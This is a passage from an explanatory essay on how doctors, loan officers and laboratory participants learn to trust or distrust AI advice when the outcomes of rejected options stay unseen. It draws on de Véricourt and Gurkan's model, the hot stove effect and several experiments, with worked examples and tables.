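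The last row of the table shows the cause. The doctor checks every false alarm but none of the 810 correct all-clears, which make up most of the AI's correct answers when a disease is rare. The 10 missed cancers also go unchecked, but they are too few to offset the unchecked correct all-clears.

### Why trust in a worse AI can rise

When most patients have the condition, the same gap favours the AI. Suppose the AI is the worse type, 80 percent of patients have the condition, and the doctor acts only when the estimated probability of the condition reaches 80 percent. Among 1,000 patients, the AI correctly flags 480 of the 800 with the condition and misses 320. It wrongly flags 80 of the 200 without the condition and clears 120.

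A doctor who follows this AI acts on 560 patients and finds that it was right about 480 of them, or 86 percent, although its true accuracy is 60 percent. The correct alarms add 194.6 to *L* and the false ones subtract 110.9, so *L* rises by an average of about 0.084 per patient. At that rate, the doctor goes from 50 to 99 percent sure that the AI is the better type after about 55 patients. The doctor never sees the 320 misses that would correct this impression.

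Lending resembles this second example if "has the condition" becomes "would repay" and an alarm becomes a recommendation to approve. Usually, most applicants would repay, and lenders want a high chance of repayment before they lend. The 320 misses are then applicants who would have repaid but whom the lender turned away on the AI's advice. In the model, the main danger for a lender is therefore continuing to trust a poor AI, while a doctor looking for a rare disease is more likely to undervalue a good one.

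### The prevalence cut-offs

When a doctor is following the AI, trust falls if prevalence is below a cut-off and rises if prevalence is above it. Setting the drift to zero gives this cut-off, which in the example is about 0.275 for the better AI and 0.695 for the worse one.

De Véricourt and Gurkan first consider a doctor who must always follow the AI. Whichever type the AI is, this doctor eventually becomes certain that it is worse if the prevalence is below the lower cut-off, and that it is better if the prevalence is above the upper cut-off. Between the cut-offs, the doctor's conclusion depends on the AI's quality and is always correct.

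### Learning from advice one ignores

They then consider a doctor who always relies on their own judgement but still notes the AI's recommendation. This doctor always learns the truth eventually, whatever the prevalence.

In the earlier example with the better AI and 10 percent prevalence, the doctor sees 1,000 patients, suspects cancer in 75 who have it and 225 who do not, and orders a biopsy for all 300. The AI is right about 90 percent of these 300 patients, or 270. Here, every correct recommendation that the doctor can check adds 0.405 to *L*, whether it was an alarm or an all-clear, and every wrong one subtracts 1.386. Trust therefore rises by an average of about 0.068 per patient across all 1,000.

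This rise comes entirely from overrides to approve. The AI had recommended against 210 of the 300 biopsies, and it was right about roughly 203 of those patients. The AI had recommended the other 90 biopsies, which lower trust slightly because about a quarter of them find no cancer. The 90 overrides to refuse, in which the doctor sent home a patient the AI had flagged, contribute nothing.

The difference lies in how cases are chosen for checking. When the doctor follows the AI, only the patients it flags get a biopsy, so its all-clears are never checked. When the doctor ignores the AI, they choose patients for biopsy based on their own suspicion, so the results include both alarms and all-clears. The AI then flags the same share of biopsied cancer patients as of all cancer patients, and the same holds for healthy patients. As a result, the evidence moves belief toward the truth on average.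 This average movement, or drift, is made up of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are and are positive whenever the two differ.

This result is in tension with *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, an article from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both authors work. The article says that consistent overriding can reinforce biased learning, but in the model, a doctor who consistently overrides is the one who is sure to learn the truth, as long as they keep comparing the AI's advice with their biopsy results. A doctor who stopped reading the advice would learn nothing further about it. Gurkan comments in the article that people lack opportunities to learn from a machine unless they continually account for its advice, which fits the theorem better.

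### What happens when the doctor can choose

In the full model the doctor moves between these two ways of working as their trust changes. The results for the example are:

| Prevalence | If the AI is better | If the AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.275 | Trust rises and falls forever | The doctor recognises it as worse |
| Between 0.275 and 0.695 | The doctor recognises it as better | The doctor recognises it as worse |
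| Above 0.695 | The doctor recognises it as better | The doctor either recognises it as worse or trusts it for good |

With the better AI at 10 percent prevalence, the doctor's trust keeps crossing the 50 percent line. When trust is above 50 percent, the doctor follows the AI, sees many false alarms and loses trust at an average of 0.088 per patient. When trust is below 50 percent, the doctor relies on their own judgement, sees the AI's all-clears confirmed and regains trust at an average of 0.068 per patient.

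These two rates also determine how often the doctor follows the AI. Since *L* does not rise or fall without limit, its gains and losses must balance in the long run, so the doctor follows the AI for about 43 percent of patients and their own judgement for the rest. They make the right decision for about 82 percent of patients, compared with 90 percent if they always followed the AI and 75 percent if they never did.

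*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* offers its findings as a new explanation for human–machine complementarity. This doctor would do better to follow the AI every time, but an observer who saw the doctor regularly use the AI and regularly overrule it might think that each had strengths the other lacked.

With the worse AI at 80 percent prevalence, trust tends to move away from 50 percent in both directions. Above 50 percent, it rises by an average of 0.084 per patient. Below 50 percent, the doctor relies on their own judgement and sees the AI fail often enough that trust falls by an average of about 0.202 per patient. Trust eventually stays on one side for good, and which side depends on where it started and on chance in the early cases. If a doctor starts out 90 percent sure that the AI is the better type, a standard bound for random walks gives at least a 73 percent chance that trust never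 falls to 50 percent. A doctor whose trust never falls that far follows the worse AI indefinitely and grows more certain that it is the better one.

An AI that makes a good first impression, through strong marketing or a run of early successes, therefore does more lasting damage when the condition is common than when it is rare. When the condition is rare, the worse AI produces so many false alarms that any doctor who follows it soon finds out that it is worse.

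### Distrust of the AI

People often override an algorithm even when it outperforms them. This tendency, known as algorithm aversion, may not require the inherent mistrust of machines that is commonly used to explain it. The doctor who keeps returning to their own judgement at 10 percent prevalence behaves in much the same way without any such mistrust. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) gives another explanation, which is that completely rational people may override an algorithm out of concern for their reputations.

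De Véricourt and Gurkan then add mistrust to the model. In one version, the doctor learns as before but gives their own judgement extra weight when estimating a patient's risk. If the extra weight is moderate, so that the doctor would still side with an AI they knew to be better and against one they knew to be worse, the long-run results keep the same form, with the same prevalence cut-offs. This kind of mistrust changes how much the doctor must trust the AI before following it, but not what they learn from each biopsy.

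The second version affects learning and has larger consequences. Whenever the AI turns out to be wrong, the doctor multiplies the change in *L* by a factor *μ* greater than 1. In the example, one error should cancel about 3.4 correct recommendations, since 1.386 is 3.4 times 0.405. If *μ* is 2, one error cancels almost seven.

At 10 percent prevalence, this bias makes the doctor use the better AI less. With *μ* = 2, their trust still keeps rising and falling, but they follow the AI for only about 11 percent of patients instead of 43 percent. If *μ* is above about 2.63, they stop following it altogether. Their trust then falls even while they go by their own judgement, whereas at lower *μ* it recovers during those periods. Among the biopsies that the doctor orders on their own suspicion, the better AI is right nine times for every error, but at this level of bias one error lowers trust by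 more than nine successes raise it. As evidence accumulates, the doctor becomes wrongly certain that the AI is the worse type.

Some overweighting can help when the condition is common. At 80 percent prevalence, a doctor with *μ* between about 1.75 and 2.63 correctly identifies both types of AI. The extra weight on visible errors makes up for the worse AI's hidden misses but is not enough to make the doctor misjudge the better AI. In other settings, the same bias can prolong undeserved distrust, so a manager would need to know how common the condition is before deciding whether correcting the bias would help.

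### When the AI has different strengths from the doctor

In the model so far, either the doctor or the AI is the more reliable one in every disagreement. De Véricourt and Gurkan also examine an AI that adds something to the doctor's judgement whichever type it is. The doctor then has to find out how best to combine the AI's advice with their own judgement.

Suppose one type of AI has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, and a second type has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The doctor's accuracy is the same as before, and the threshold again equals the prevalence. The first type rarely misses a cancer but raises many false alarms, so the best policy is to order a biopsy only if the doctor suspects cancer and the AI also flags it. The second type raises few false alarms but misses more cancers, so the best policy is to order a biopsy if either the doctor suspects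 cancer or the AI flags it.

A doctor who has the first type of AI always recognises it, but one who has the second may fail to, whatever the prevalence. The first type raises more alarms than the second among both patients with cancer and healthy ones, so every alarm the doctor checks is evidence for the first type, whatever the biopsy finds. In this example, once the doctor is more than about 64 percent sure that they have the first type, they order biopsies only when both judgements are positive. From then on, every result they see comes from an alarm and strengthens that belief, so nothing can reverse it.

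If a doctor's AI is actually the second type, this mistake leads them to send home patients whom the AI flagged but they did not suspect, even though its alarms are reliable enough to justify a biopsy. In these cases the doctor overrides the AI by refusing a biopsy, so they never see an outcome that could reveal the mistake.

### Whether missing outcomes are really to blame

In the appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan test their explanation by changing how the doctor learns. In the first variation, the doctor still orders the same biopsies for any given level of trust, but also learns from cases without a biopsy. In those cases, the doctor compares how likely each type of AI would have been to produce the observed pair of judgements. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this doctor always learns the AI's true type, at any prevalence.

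This is possible because the two AIs raise alarms at different rates. At 10 percent prevalence, the better AI raises an alarm for 18 percent of patients and the worse one for 42 percent. A doctor who knew these figures could tell the two apart by counting alarms, without any biopsies. Each all-clear is modest evidence for the better AI, because it gives more all-clears than the worse one when the disease is rare.

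Suppose the doctor is following the better AI. The odds that the AI is the better type should rise by a factor of 1.47 when the AI gives an all-clear and the doctor doesn't suspect cancer either, and still by a factor of 1.27 when the doctor suspects cancer but accepts the all-clear. Including this evidence turns the average loss of 0.088 per patient into a gain of about 0.197.

Agreement between the doctor and the AI is evidence only to the extent that one type of AI would produce it more often than the other, so it can count against the AI. At 80 percent prevalence, the better AI would give few all-clears, so an all-clear that the doctor agrees with slightly lowers the odds that the AI is the better type, multiplying them by 0.91. An all-clear for a patient whom the doctor suspects of having the condition multiplies them by 0.39.

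In the second variation, the doctor sees every patient's true condition, whether or not they order a biopsy, and again always learns the truth about the AI. In the example, trust in the better AI then rises by 0.226 per patient, only a little faster than the 0.197 at 10 percent prevalence when the doctor makes full use of the unchecked cases.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a doctor who gives the unchecked cases some weight, but less than they deserve. In both failing examples, the better AI at 10 percent prevalence and the worse AI at 80 percent, this doctor reaches the truth about the AI if they give these cases more than about 31 percent of their proper weight.

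With the same numbers, a doctor could also avoid losing trust in the better AI by using only the biopsy results to judge it on the share of its alarms that are correct. At 10 percent prevalence, that share should be half for the better AI and 14 percent for the worse one. A doctor who follows the better AI would find that half of its alarms are correct, so their trust would rise. In the original model, trust falls because the doctor considers how likely each type of AI was to flag this healthy patient, but forgets that they would never have learned the patient was healthy if the AI had given an all-clear.

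The failure therefore requires both missing outcomes and a doctor who ignores why they are missing. A hospital could in principle help without performing any extra biopsies, by telling doctors how many alarms and correct alarms to expect.

In practice it would be hard to rely on this alone. The doctor in the model knows the prevalence, their own accuracy and the accuracy of each possible AI. Few real users know any of these, and wrong figures can lead to wrong conclusions. The calculation also assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. If both tend to miss the same cancers, a shared all-clear is less reassuring than the model implies. A user who sees every outcome needs far less background knowledge, because they can count the AI's errors directly.

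### Real users and later models

De Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who makes one mistake but is otherwise an excellent statistician. Recent experiments raise doubts about whether people are otherwise such good statisticians. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 78.6 percent of participants' estimates did not change after they received an AI recommendation, even though the AI was right 76 percent of the time on average and the participants' initial estimates only 61 percent. This is partly because the AI often agreed with the initial estimates. The figures describe participants' answers to the question they were given, so they bear on how the doctor combines the AI's judgement with their own rather than on how trust in the AI develops.

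*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates whether repeated evidence changes people's reported beliefs about an AI at all from how much those beliefs change when they do. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, every checked case changes the doctor's trust. A doctor whose trust changed only after striking results could behave quite differently, depending on which results they found striking. *The Belief Update Gate* also cites Lu and Yin, who found that people with limited feedback on an AI's performance fall back on rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on it too much or too little.

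In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulates 400 users who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it, which takes effort. They learn whether an answer is right only if they check it. An unchecked answer still affects their trust, but the signal is weaker and biased in the AI's favour. Trust can therefore grow through use alone, whereas de Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor learns nothing from an unchecked case. Users can also accept an answer and still verify it, which the doctor cannot do with an all-clear.

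In Biswas's model, users also influence one another. When they shared only their experiences, their opinions of the AI converged but their average over-reliance hardly changed. When users became more inclined to accept answers unchecked after seeing colleagues do so, over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51 on an index that counts the errors in answers accepted without checking. Fewer people then checked, so fewer found out whether the answers were right. Making colleagues' checks visible, or weakening the influence of their unchecked use, reversed the effect in the simulations. Like de Véricourt and Gurkan's results, these come from assumed rules of behaviour, and Biswas presents them as hypotheses to test in experiments.

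Both models hold the AI's quality fixed. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies a system in which the AI's recommendations change the human decisions that later become data. A description of the project, *A Dynamic Model of Human-ML Collaboration*, gives the example of a company developing an AI to predict diagnoses when doctors' own diagnoses can be wrong and the truth is often too expensive to establish. In such a system, it is hard to know whether learning will settle close to the truth, stop short of it, or never settle. Retraining might also make a doctor's accurate view of the AI out of date.

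## How people learn when rejected options produce no evidence

The doctor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model regains trust in a good AI by continuing to compare its advice with the results of biopsies the doctor orders on their own suspicion. Real people may be less diligent, and can drop an adviser after a bad start, before they have seen enough to judge it. They can also assume that results they never saw matched their expectations. Either habit could make distrust permanent. Most research on these habits comes from general theories of learning and laboratory tasks without an AI adviser, so it applies only partly to AI users.

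### Giving up after a bad start

Suppose an AI keeps recommending loans to applicants whom a loan officer would refuse. At first, the officer follows its advice and sees whether each borrower repays. The AI is right in 70 percent of these disagreements. As soon as defaults outnumber repayments, the officer goes back to refusing such applicants permanently.

Let *g* be the chance that the officer ever gives up. With probability 0.3 the AI fails in the first disagreement, and the officer gives up at once. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and the tally must then fall by two before the officer gives up. The chance that it ever falls by one is *g*, so the chance that it ever falls by two is *g*². Therefore

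*g* = 0.3 + 0.7*g*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7. The smaller one is correct, because an AI that succeeds more often than it fails may build a lead that it never loses. The officer therefore has a 43 percent chance of abandoning an AI that is right in 70 percent of disagreements. For an AI that is right in only 30 percent, the equation becomes *g* = 0.7 + 0.3*g*². Its only solution between 0 and 1 is 1, so the officer always abandons that AI eventually.

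The officer's rule thus rejects every bad AI but also many good ones. Most of these mistaken rejections happen immediately, with 30 of the 43 percentage points coming from officers whose first trial of the AI ends in a default.

If 100 officers used the same good AI under this rule, about 43 would give up on it. On average, these officers would have seen it succeed in only 11 percent of the disagreements in which they followed it. The other 57 would eventually see a success rate close to 70 percent. A manager who asked all 100 how often the AI had been right would get an average answer of about 45 percent, even if every officer remembered their cases perfectly. Waiting longer would not raise the average much, because the officers with the lowest opinions of the AI have stopped collecting evidence.

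The next table shows that it helps a great deal if officers wait until failures outnumber successes by a slightly larger margin.

| Margin at which the officer gives up | Chance of abandoning an AI that is right 70% of the time | Average number of disagreements before dropping an AI that is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 5 |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 12.5 |

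Raising the margin from one to three leads an officer with the bad AI to make two extra wrong decisions. An officer who wrongly abandons the good AI makes 40 more wrong decisions in every 100 later disagreements. The larger margin is therefore worthwhile unless a single failure is extremely harmful or the officer already has strong reasons to think the AI is bad.

This pattern is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) explores how learning from experience could explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture. People who overestimate an option discover their mistake because they keep choosing it, but they stop choosing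 options they underestimate and so keep the mistaken belief. A workforce can therefore look prejudiced against an AI system when many of its members had bad luck with it early on.

Few people follow a rule as strict as the officer's, but the effect does not require them to drop an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose a disliked option less often. Suppose two officers each follow the good AI in ten disagreements. It is right five times for the first officer and nine times for the second, averaging the true 70 percent. In the next ten disagreements, the first officer follows it only twice and the second follows it every time. If it is right in 70 percent of these new cases, the first officer's overall figure rises to 53 percent and the second's falls to 80 percent, which lowers the average to 67 percent. If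 both had followed the AI ten more times, their figures would have been 60 and 80 percent, and the average would have stayed at 70. The bias is smaller than with the strict rule, and it can shrink as the first officer slowly collects more evidence.

Learning also depends on the direction of the disagreement. The officer in these examples stops learning because every override refuses a loan the AI recommended. Overrides that approve a loan still produce results, and a string of defaults could restore the officer's trust in the AI's warnings. Those defaults are weaker evidence about its recommendations to lend, unless the officer assumes that an AI that is good at identifying bad loans is also good at identifying sound ones.

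Users can see when a recommendation to act turns out badly, but not when a refusal was a mistake, because they never see how the rejected option would have turned out. A user who learns only from bad experiences would therefore tend to lose faith in an AI's recommendations to act, keep accepting its warnings, and refuse more and more often.

### Filling in results nobody saw

In the hot stove effect, a missing result leaves the user's opinion unchanged. A missing result can do more harm if the user imagines what it would have been. A loan officer who refuses an applicant usually believes the applicant would default, and may later remember the case as a default avoided.

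*Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 study by Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, used experiments with a simple decision task to examine how people learn from selective feedback. People reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task rather than simply recording the outcomes they observed. Learning from selective and biased feedback did not impair their performance, contrary to a common worry.

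The two findings are consistent if people's expectations were roughly correct. Someone who refuses 100 applicants, 95 of whom would have defaulted, and counts all 100 as correct refusals is wrong about only five. Leaving the refused applicants out of the count could be worse, because the remaining applicants are a selected group. Filling in the missing outcomes is harmful when the expectation is wrong, because refused applicants produce no results that could correct it.

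In the example with 1,000 loan applications, the officers' expectations were very wrong, since only 21 of the 140 applicants they refused against the AI's advice would have defaulted. An officer who counted all 140 refusals as correct, along with the 42 good loans made against its advice, would conclude that overrides were right in 182 of 200 cases, or 91 percent. The next table compares this habit with counting only the visible results.

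| | Truth | Counting only visible results | Counting every refusal as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 78.5% | 88.1% | 54.6% |
| Overrides that were right | 31.5% | 70% | 91% |
| Officers' decisions that were right | 68.7% | 88.1% | 92.6% |
| AI recommendations that were right | 76.1% | 84.2% | 76.2% |

In the last row, an officer who counts every refusal as correct gets the AI's overall accuracy almost exactly right, because two mistakes cancel out. The officer gives the AI too much credit for the 240 applicants whom both refused and none for the 140 whom only the officer refused. This officer would think the AI was right in only 9 percent of the overrides, when it was right in 68.5 percent. Asking users how accurate an AI is overall may therefore not reveal that they badly misjudge its accuracy when they disagree with it.

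The 91 percent is the highest success rate that the lender's records allow, and it depends on the officer's assumption that every refusal was right. An officer who believed that only 80 percent of the refusals were right would arrive at 77 percent. Each 10-point change in the share of refusals assumed to be right changes the apparent success rate by 7 points. The rate therefore largely reflects the officer's existing confidence, even though it looks like something learned from experience.

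Filling in can also make the hot stove effect harder to reverse. Suppose an officer gives up on the AI after one failure and then refuses the next 20 applicants it recommends. If the officer records nothing for those 20, the AI's record stays at one failure, and two later successes would give it more successes than failures. If the officer counts each refusal as another failure, the record becomes 21 failures and no successes. Even if someone then persuaded the officer to try the AI again, it would take a long run of good results to change the officer's mind.

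*Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) tested how missing feedback on rejected cases affects people's decisions. Participants judged a series of cases from several cues, much as an employer judges job applicants from their qualifications. One group received feedback after every decision. Another received it only after positive decisions, as an employer learns only about the people it hires. The share of cases that deserved a positive decision was 20, 50 or 80 percent.

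Participants who saw every outcome performed best, but after 300 practice cases their advantage was small. The groups differed more clearly in how often they made positive decisions. When 50 or 80 percent of cases deserved a positive decision, participants who received feedback only after positive decisions made fewer of them than those who saw every outcome. When only 20 percent deserved one, both groups ended up with about the same rate, although the group with selective feedback took longer to reach it.

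This is what one would expect from people who assume their refusals were correct. They see their mistaken acceptances but not their mistaken refusals, so every error they see is a reason to be stricter. The assumption does little damage when good cases are rare, because it is mostly true, but it makes people too cautious when good cases are common, because many of the refused ones were good. Stewart and colleagues regard their results as partial support for the idea that people fill in missing outcomes, and their simulations suggest that participants may have been overconfident about decisions that brought no feedback.

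The hot stove effect could also have contributed, because participants might have refused cases similar to ones that had gone badly. Avoiding such cases and filling in missing outcomes both lead to too few positive decisions, so researchers cannot tell from that result alone which was responsible. The cause affects how the problem can be corrected. A user who lacks evidence may change their mind after seeing a few of the missing outcomes, but a user who has filled in the gaps must first accept that many of their remembered successes never happened.

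### People who see only the projects that go ahead

People can also misread selective feedback by leaving out the missing cases and treating the visible ones as typical. This makes them too optimistic about the option they can observe, whereas filling in the missing cases by counting every refusal as correct makes them too pessimistic.

*Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018) describes a laboratory task that someone who understood the problem could solve completely. In each of 100 rounds, a participant recommended either a risky project or a safe one. The risky project paid 5 points if it was good and 1 point if it was bad. The safe project paid between 1.25 and 4.75 points, and the participant knew the amount in advance. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided which project went ahead. The participant then saw what both computers had recommended,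 but learned whether the risky project was good only if it had gone ahead.

The risky project was good in a quarter of the rounds, although participants did not know this. For 68 participants, the computers made their recommendations at random, so the projects that went ahead were no better than the rest and their results were representative of all the projects. For the other 66, both computers' recommendations were informative. Each computer always recommended the risky project when it was good and recommended it one-third of the time when it was bad. Both groups received the same instructions and had to learn from experience whether the recommendations were informative.

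With informed computers, a participant's vote could decide the outcome only if the computers disagreed, and they never disagreed about a good project. So whenever a participant's vote caused the risky project to go ahead, that project was bad. The best policy was to recommend the safe project every time. Participants could discover this without calculating probabilities, by looking back at the rounds in which the computers had disagreed.

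Esponda and Vespa illustrate this with a sample record of 12 rounds. The risky project went ahead in eight rounds and was good in four of those, so it seems to have a 50% chance of being good. But the participant's vote was decisive in three of the eight, and the project was bad in all three.

Participants' votes also affected how good the visible results looked. Suppose someone votes for the risky project half the time. In 100 typical rounds, all 25 good projects go ahead. So do 25 of the 75 bad ones, about 8 because both computers recommend them and about 17 because the participant breaks a tie in their favour, so half of the visible projects are good. Someone who never votes for the risky project sees only the 25 good ones and about 8 bad ones, a success rate of 75 percent. Someone who always votes for it sees a success rate of 37.5 percent. The more cautious a person is, the better the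 risky option looks. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, and it happens because projects that both computers recommend go ahead and produce evidence even when the participant votes against them.

After the last round, participants estimated how often the risky project was good and earned a $2 bonus if they came within 5 percentage points.

| Average share of good projects | Random computers | Informed computers |
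|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Rounds in which the risky project went ahead | 24.9% | 56.1% |
| Participants' estimates | 30.6% | 48.4% |

Participants with informed computers paid attention to what they saw but adjusted little for what was missing. They estimated that the risky project was good 44.6 percent of the time when their own vote was decisive, although it was never good in those rounds. Only three correctly explained the best policy in writing.

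Participants' choices matched their beliefs. About 80 percent of them followed the same rule in all of the last ten rounds. On average, those in the group with random computers recommended the risky project if the safe one was worth less than about 1.90 points. With informed computers, this threshold was about 2.29, so participants in that group recommended the risky project more often, even though they should never have recommended it.

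The result also helps show when people fill in missing outcomes. With informed computers, every risky project that did not go ahead was bad, because both computers would have recommended a good one. A participant who assumed that all the unseen projects were bad would have reached the true share of 25.6 percent. The average estimate was almost twice as high, so most participants cannot have made this assumption.

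A likely reason for the difference from Stewart and colleagues' results is that Esponda and Vespa's participants had no information about the individual project when they voted, so they had no particular expectation to substitute for the missing outcome. Participants who judged cases from cues, like a loan officer reading an application, had an opinion about each case they refused. If this is right, an officer is more likely to fill in the outcomes of their own refusals with what they expected, while a manager who sees only repayment statistics is more likely to forget that the refused applicants exist.

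Participants partly allowed for selection, though they didn't seem to understand it. Their thresholds were lower than Esponda and Vespa's model predicts for people who take the visible results at face value. They reacted more strongly to bad results when they felt responsible. Across both groups, a bad result lowered the threshold by an average of 0.092 points if the participant's vote had been decisive and 0.024 points if it had not. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the typical participant gave decisive rounds four to five times as much weight as other rounds. The extra weight helped only a little, because with informed computers the vote was decisive in just a third of rounds.

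Low stakes may explain part of the failure. A risk-neutral participant who took the visible results at face value would still have earned about 94 percent of the best possible payoff. But the incentives were similar in the group with random computers, and that group did fairly well. In some earlier experiments, where participants knew the underlying probabilities, nearly half worked out the right policy. Learning from selective results seems to make the problem harder, even when the record contains enough information to solve it.

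Participants in this study saw the computers' recommendations only after voting, so the computers were fellow voters rather than advisers, but the lesson about decisive votes still applies to AI advice. A user deciding whether to override an AI needs to know how often it is right when they disagree, and its record across all visible cases can be a poor guide to that. The laboratory participants could find the relevant rounds in their own records, but a loan officer can see how an override turned out only after approving a loan the AI recommended rejecting.

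### When the adviser is an algorithm

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, studied people who could repeatedly accept or reject an algorithm's advice. In the United Kingdom, 600 people completed their online experiment, which involved repeatedly choosing one of ten boxes that gave different numbers of points on average. The points from each choice were partly random, so a good box could give a low score at first. Participants first played alone, and then most received advice from a learning algorithm while a control group continued without it.

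Bao and colleagues point out that participants who are sceptical at first and reject the advice may have fewer chances to find out how good it is. This condition produces the hot stove effect, but the experiment was not designed to measure whether early bad luck led people to abandon the algorithm. Advice improved participants' choices on average, so early scepticism cannot have cancelled out its benefits for the group as a whole, though a minority may still have given up on it.

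The experiment compared three versions of the algorithm, which differed in how readily they recommended boxes whose value was still uncertain. Participants were more likely to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did. Bao and colleagues suggest that people may take consistent recommendations as a sign of expertise. If lenders and doctors react the same way, they will be especially likely to override an AI when it recommends trying something uncertain, which is when they would learn the most from following it.

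Rejecting the advice also affected what the algorithm could learn, because it based its recommendations on the results of the boxes participants chose. Overriding a lender's AI similarly affects what it can learn if the lender retrains it on repayment records.

Real work differs from the laboratory tasks in another way that could make early disappointment more common. Participants saw each result immediately, whereas a loan can take years to repay. Defaults often come before the last instalment, so failures can become certain sooner than successes. Suppose an officer grants ten three-year loans on the AI's advice, and three borrowers default in the first year while the other seven eventually repay in full. An officer who judged the AI only on finished cases would see three failures and no successes after a year and stop using it, although it was right about seven of the ten. Counting loans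 with up-to-date payments as provisional successes would give a fairer picture, but some of those borrowers may still default later.

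## How users judge AI advice without outcome feedback

A loan officer who never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid may in effect judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. If the officer is sure that an applicant would default and the AI recommends the loan, the officer may conclude that the AI is wrong. An officer who counts every refusal as a default avoided will also count an AI error each time they refuse someone the AI recommended.

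In principle, users can learn about an AI from whether it agrees with them. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved this for a doctor who learns from unchecked cases, but they assumed that the doctor knew how often each type of AI should agree. Real users don't know this.

### Agreement on cases the user feels sure about

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people judge an AI by how much it agrees with them. The paper mentions college admissions as a setting where outcomes are missing, but its own task used real speed dates. Online workers read 22 facts about a speed dater and their date, such as their ages and how attractive the dater found the date, and predicted whether the dater wanted to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

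In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 tasks that participants in a pilot study had felt confident about, though the majority's answer was wrong on six of them. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions to match the majority's answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of the tasks, while keeping its accuracy at 70 percent. Whenever they made the model wrong on a task that most people got right, they made it right on one that most people got wrong. Participants never learned the correct answers.

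Everyone then did ten tasks on which people tended to feel unsure, and all three models gave the same predictions. People whose model had agreed with them more often now followed it more. The 40 and 100 percent groups differed by 0.49 standard deviations in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing, and by 0.34 in how often their final answer matched it, which are small to medium effects. People also followed the more agreeable model more when it was wrong, and they rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

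The 100 percent model repeated all six of the majority's mistakes, so it could not have corrected any of them. The 40 percent model was right on those six tasks but wrong on six others. It matched the majority on eight tasks, and both were right on all eight. Its agreement was therefore strong evidence that an answer was correct, while the 100 percent model's agreement was no evidence. Participants nevertheless relied more on the 100 percent model.

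In the second experiment, 466 participants also learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 tasks, which was either 50 or 80 percent, before they did the last ten. Those who saw the higher figure relied on the model more, by 0.39 standard deviations in final agreement and 0.32 in switching. Past agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Among those who saw the 80 percent figure, people the model had agreed with more relied on it slightly less, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people who have often disagreed with a model may begin to doubt their own judgement when they learn that the model is accurate.

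A single accuracy figure was thus enough to stop users from judging the AI by how much it agreed with them. A lender would struggle to give its officers a correct figure, since accuracy measured only on approved loans can be misleading.

A third experiment, again without feedback, examined how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. It had 402 participants, but Lu and Yin analysed only 308 because the groups had experienced different amounts of agreement. Disagreements on tasks that people felt sure about reduced reliance by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation if people had also felt sure when they agreed with the model, but had no detectable effect if most of the agreement came on tasks where they felt unsure. People who feel they lack expertise may therefore keep relying on a model even when it contradicts the few things they are sure of.

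### When agreement is a sound guide

Suppose a user and an AI each make yes-or-no decisions, with accuracy *a* for the user and *b* for the AI, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) uses this formula to explain how people could judge advisers without feedback. A user who is right 70 percent of the time would agree with an 80 percent accurate AI in 62 percent of cases and with a 60 percent accurate one in 54 percent, so more agreement indicates a better AI for this user. But even a perfect AI would agree with them only 70 percent of the time, so a user who takes the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy can never discover that the AI is more accurate than they are.

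Agreement is also a weaker cue to the AI's accuracy when the user is less competent. If the AI's accuracy rises by 10 points, agreement rises by 8 points for a user who is right 90 percent of the time, 4 points for one who is right 70 percent of the time, and not at all for one who is guessing.

Even a competent user needs many cases to tell two AIs apart by their agreement rates. The user would need about 300 cases with each AI for the gap between 54 and 62 percent agreement to be twice its standard error. A user who saw every outcome would need about 40 cases with each to compare accuracies of 60 and 80 percent to the same standard.

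Users can learn more from an AI's agreement if they consider how confident they were in their own answers. Suppose a user is right in 90 percent of the cases they feel sure about and guesses the rest. Both AIs agree with half of the guesses. In the sure cases, the better AI agrees 74 percent of the time and the worse one 58 percent, a gap of 16 points. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give agreement more weight when they feel confident, which they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Users can even recognize an adviser who is better than they are this way, provided that their confidence is justified.

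All of this fails if the user and the AI make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same incomplete information. The next table compares four AIs over 100 cases, of which the user gets 70 right. The last two rows use profiles from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment.

| AI | Agrees when user is right (70 cases) | Agrees when user is wrong (30 cases) | Agreement | Accuracy | AI right when they disagree |
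|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, more accurate | 56 | 6 | 62% | 80% | 24 of 38 |
| Independent, less accurate | 42 | 12 | 54% | 60% | 18 of 46 |
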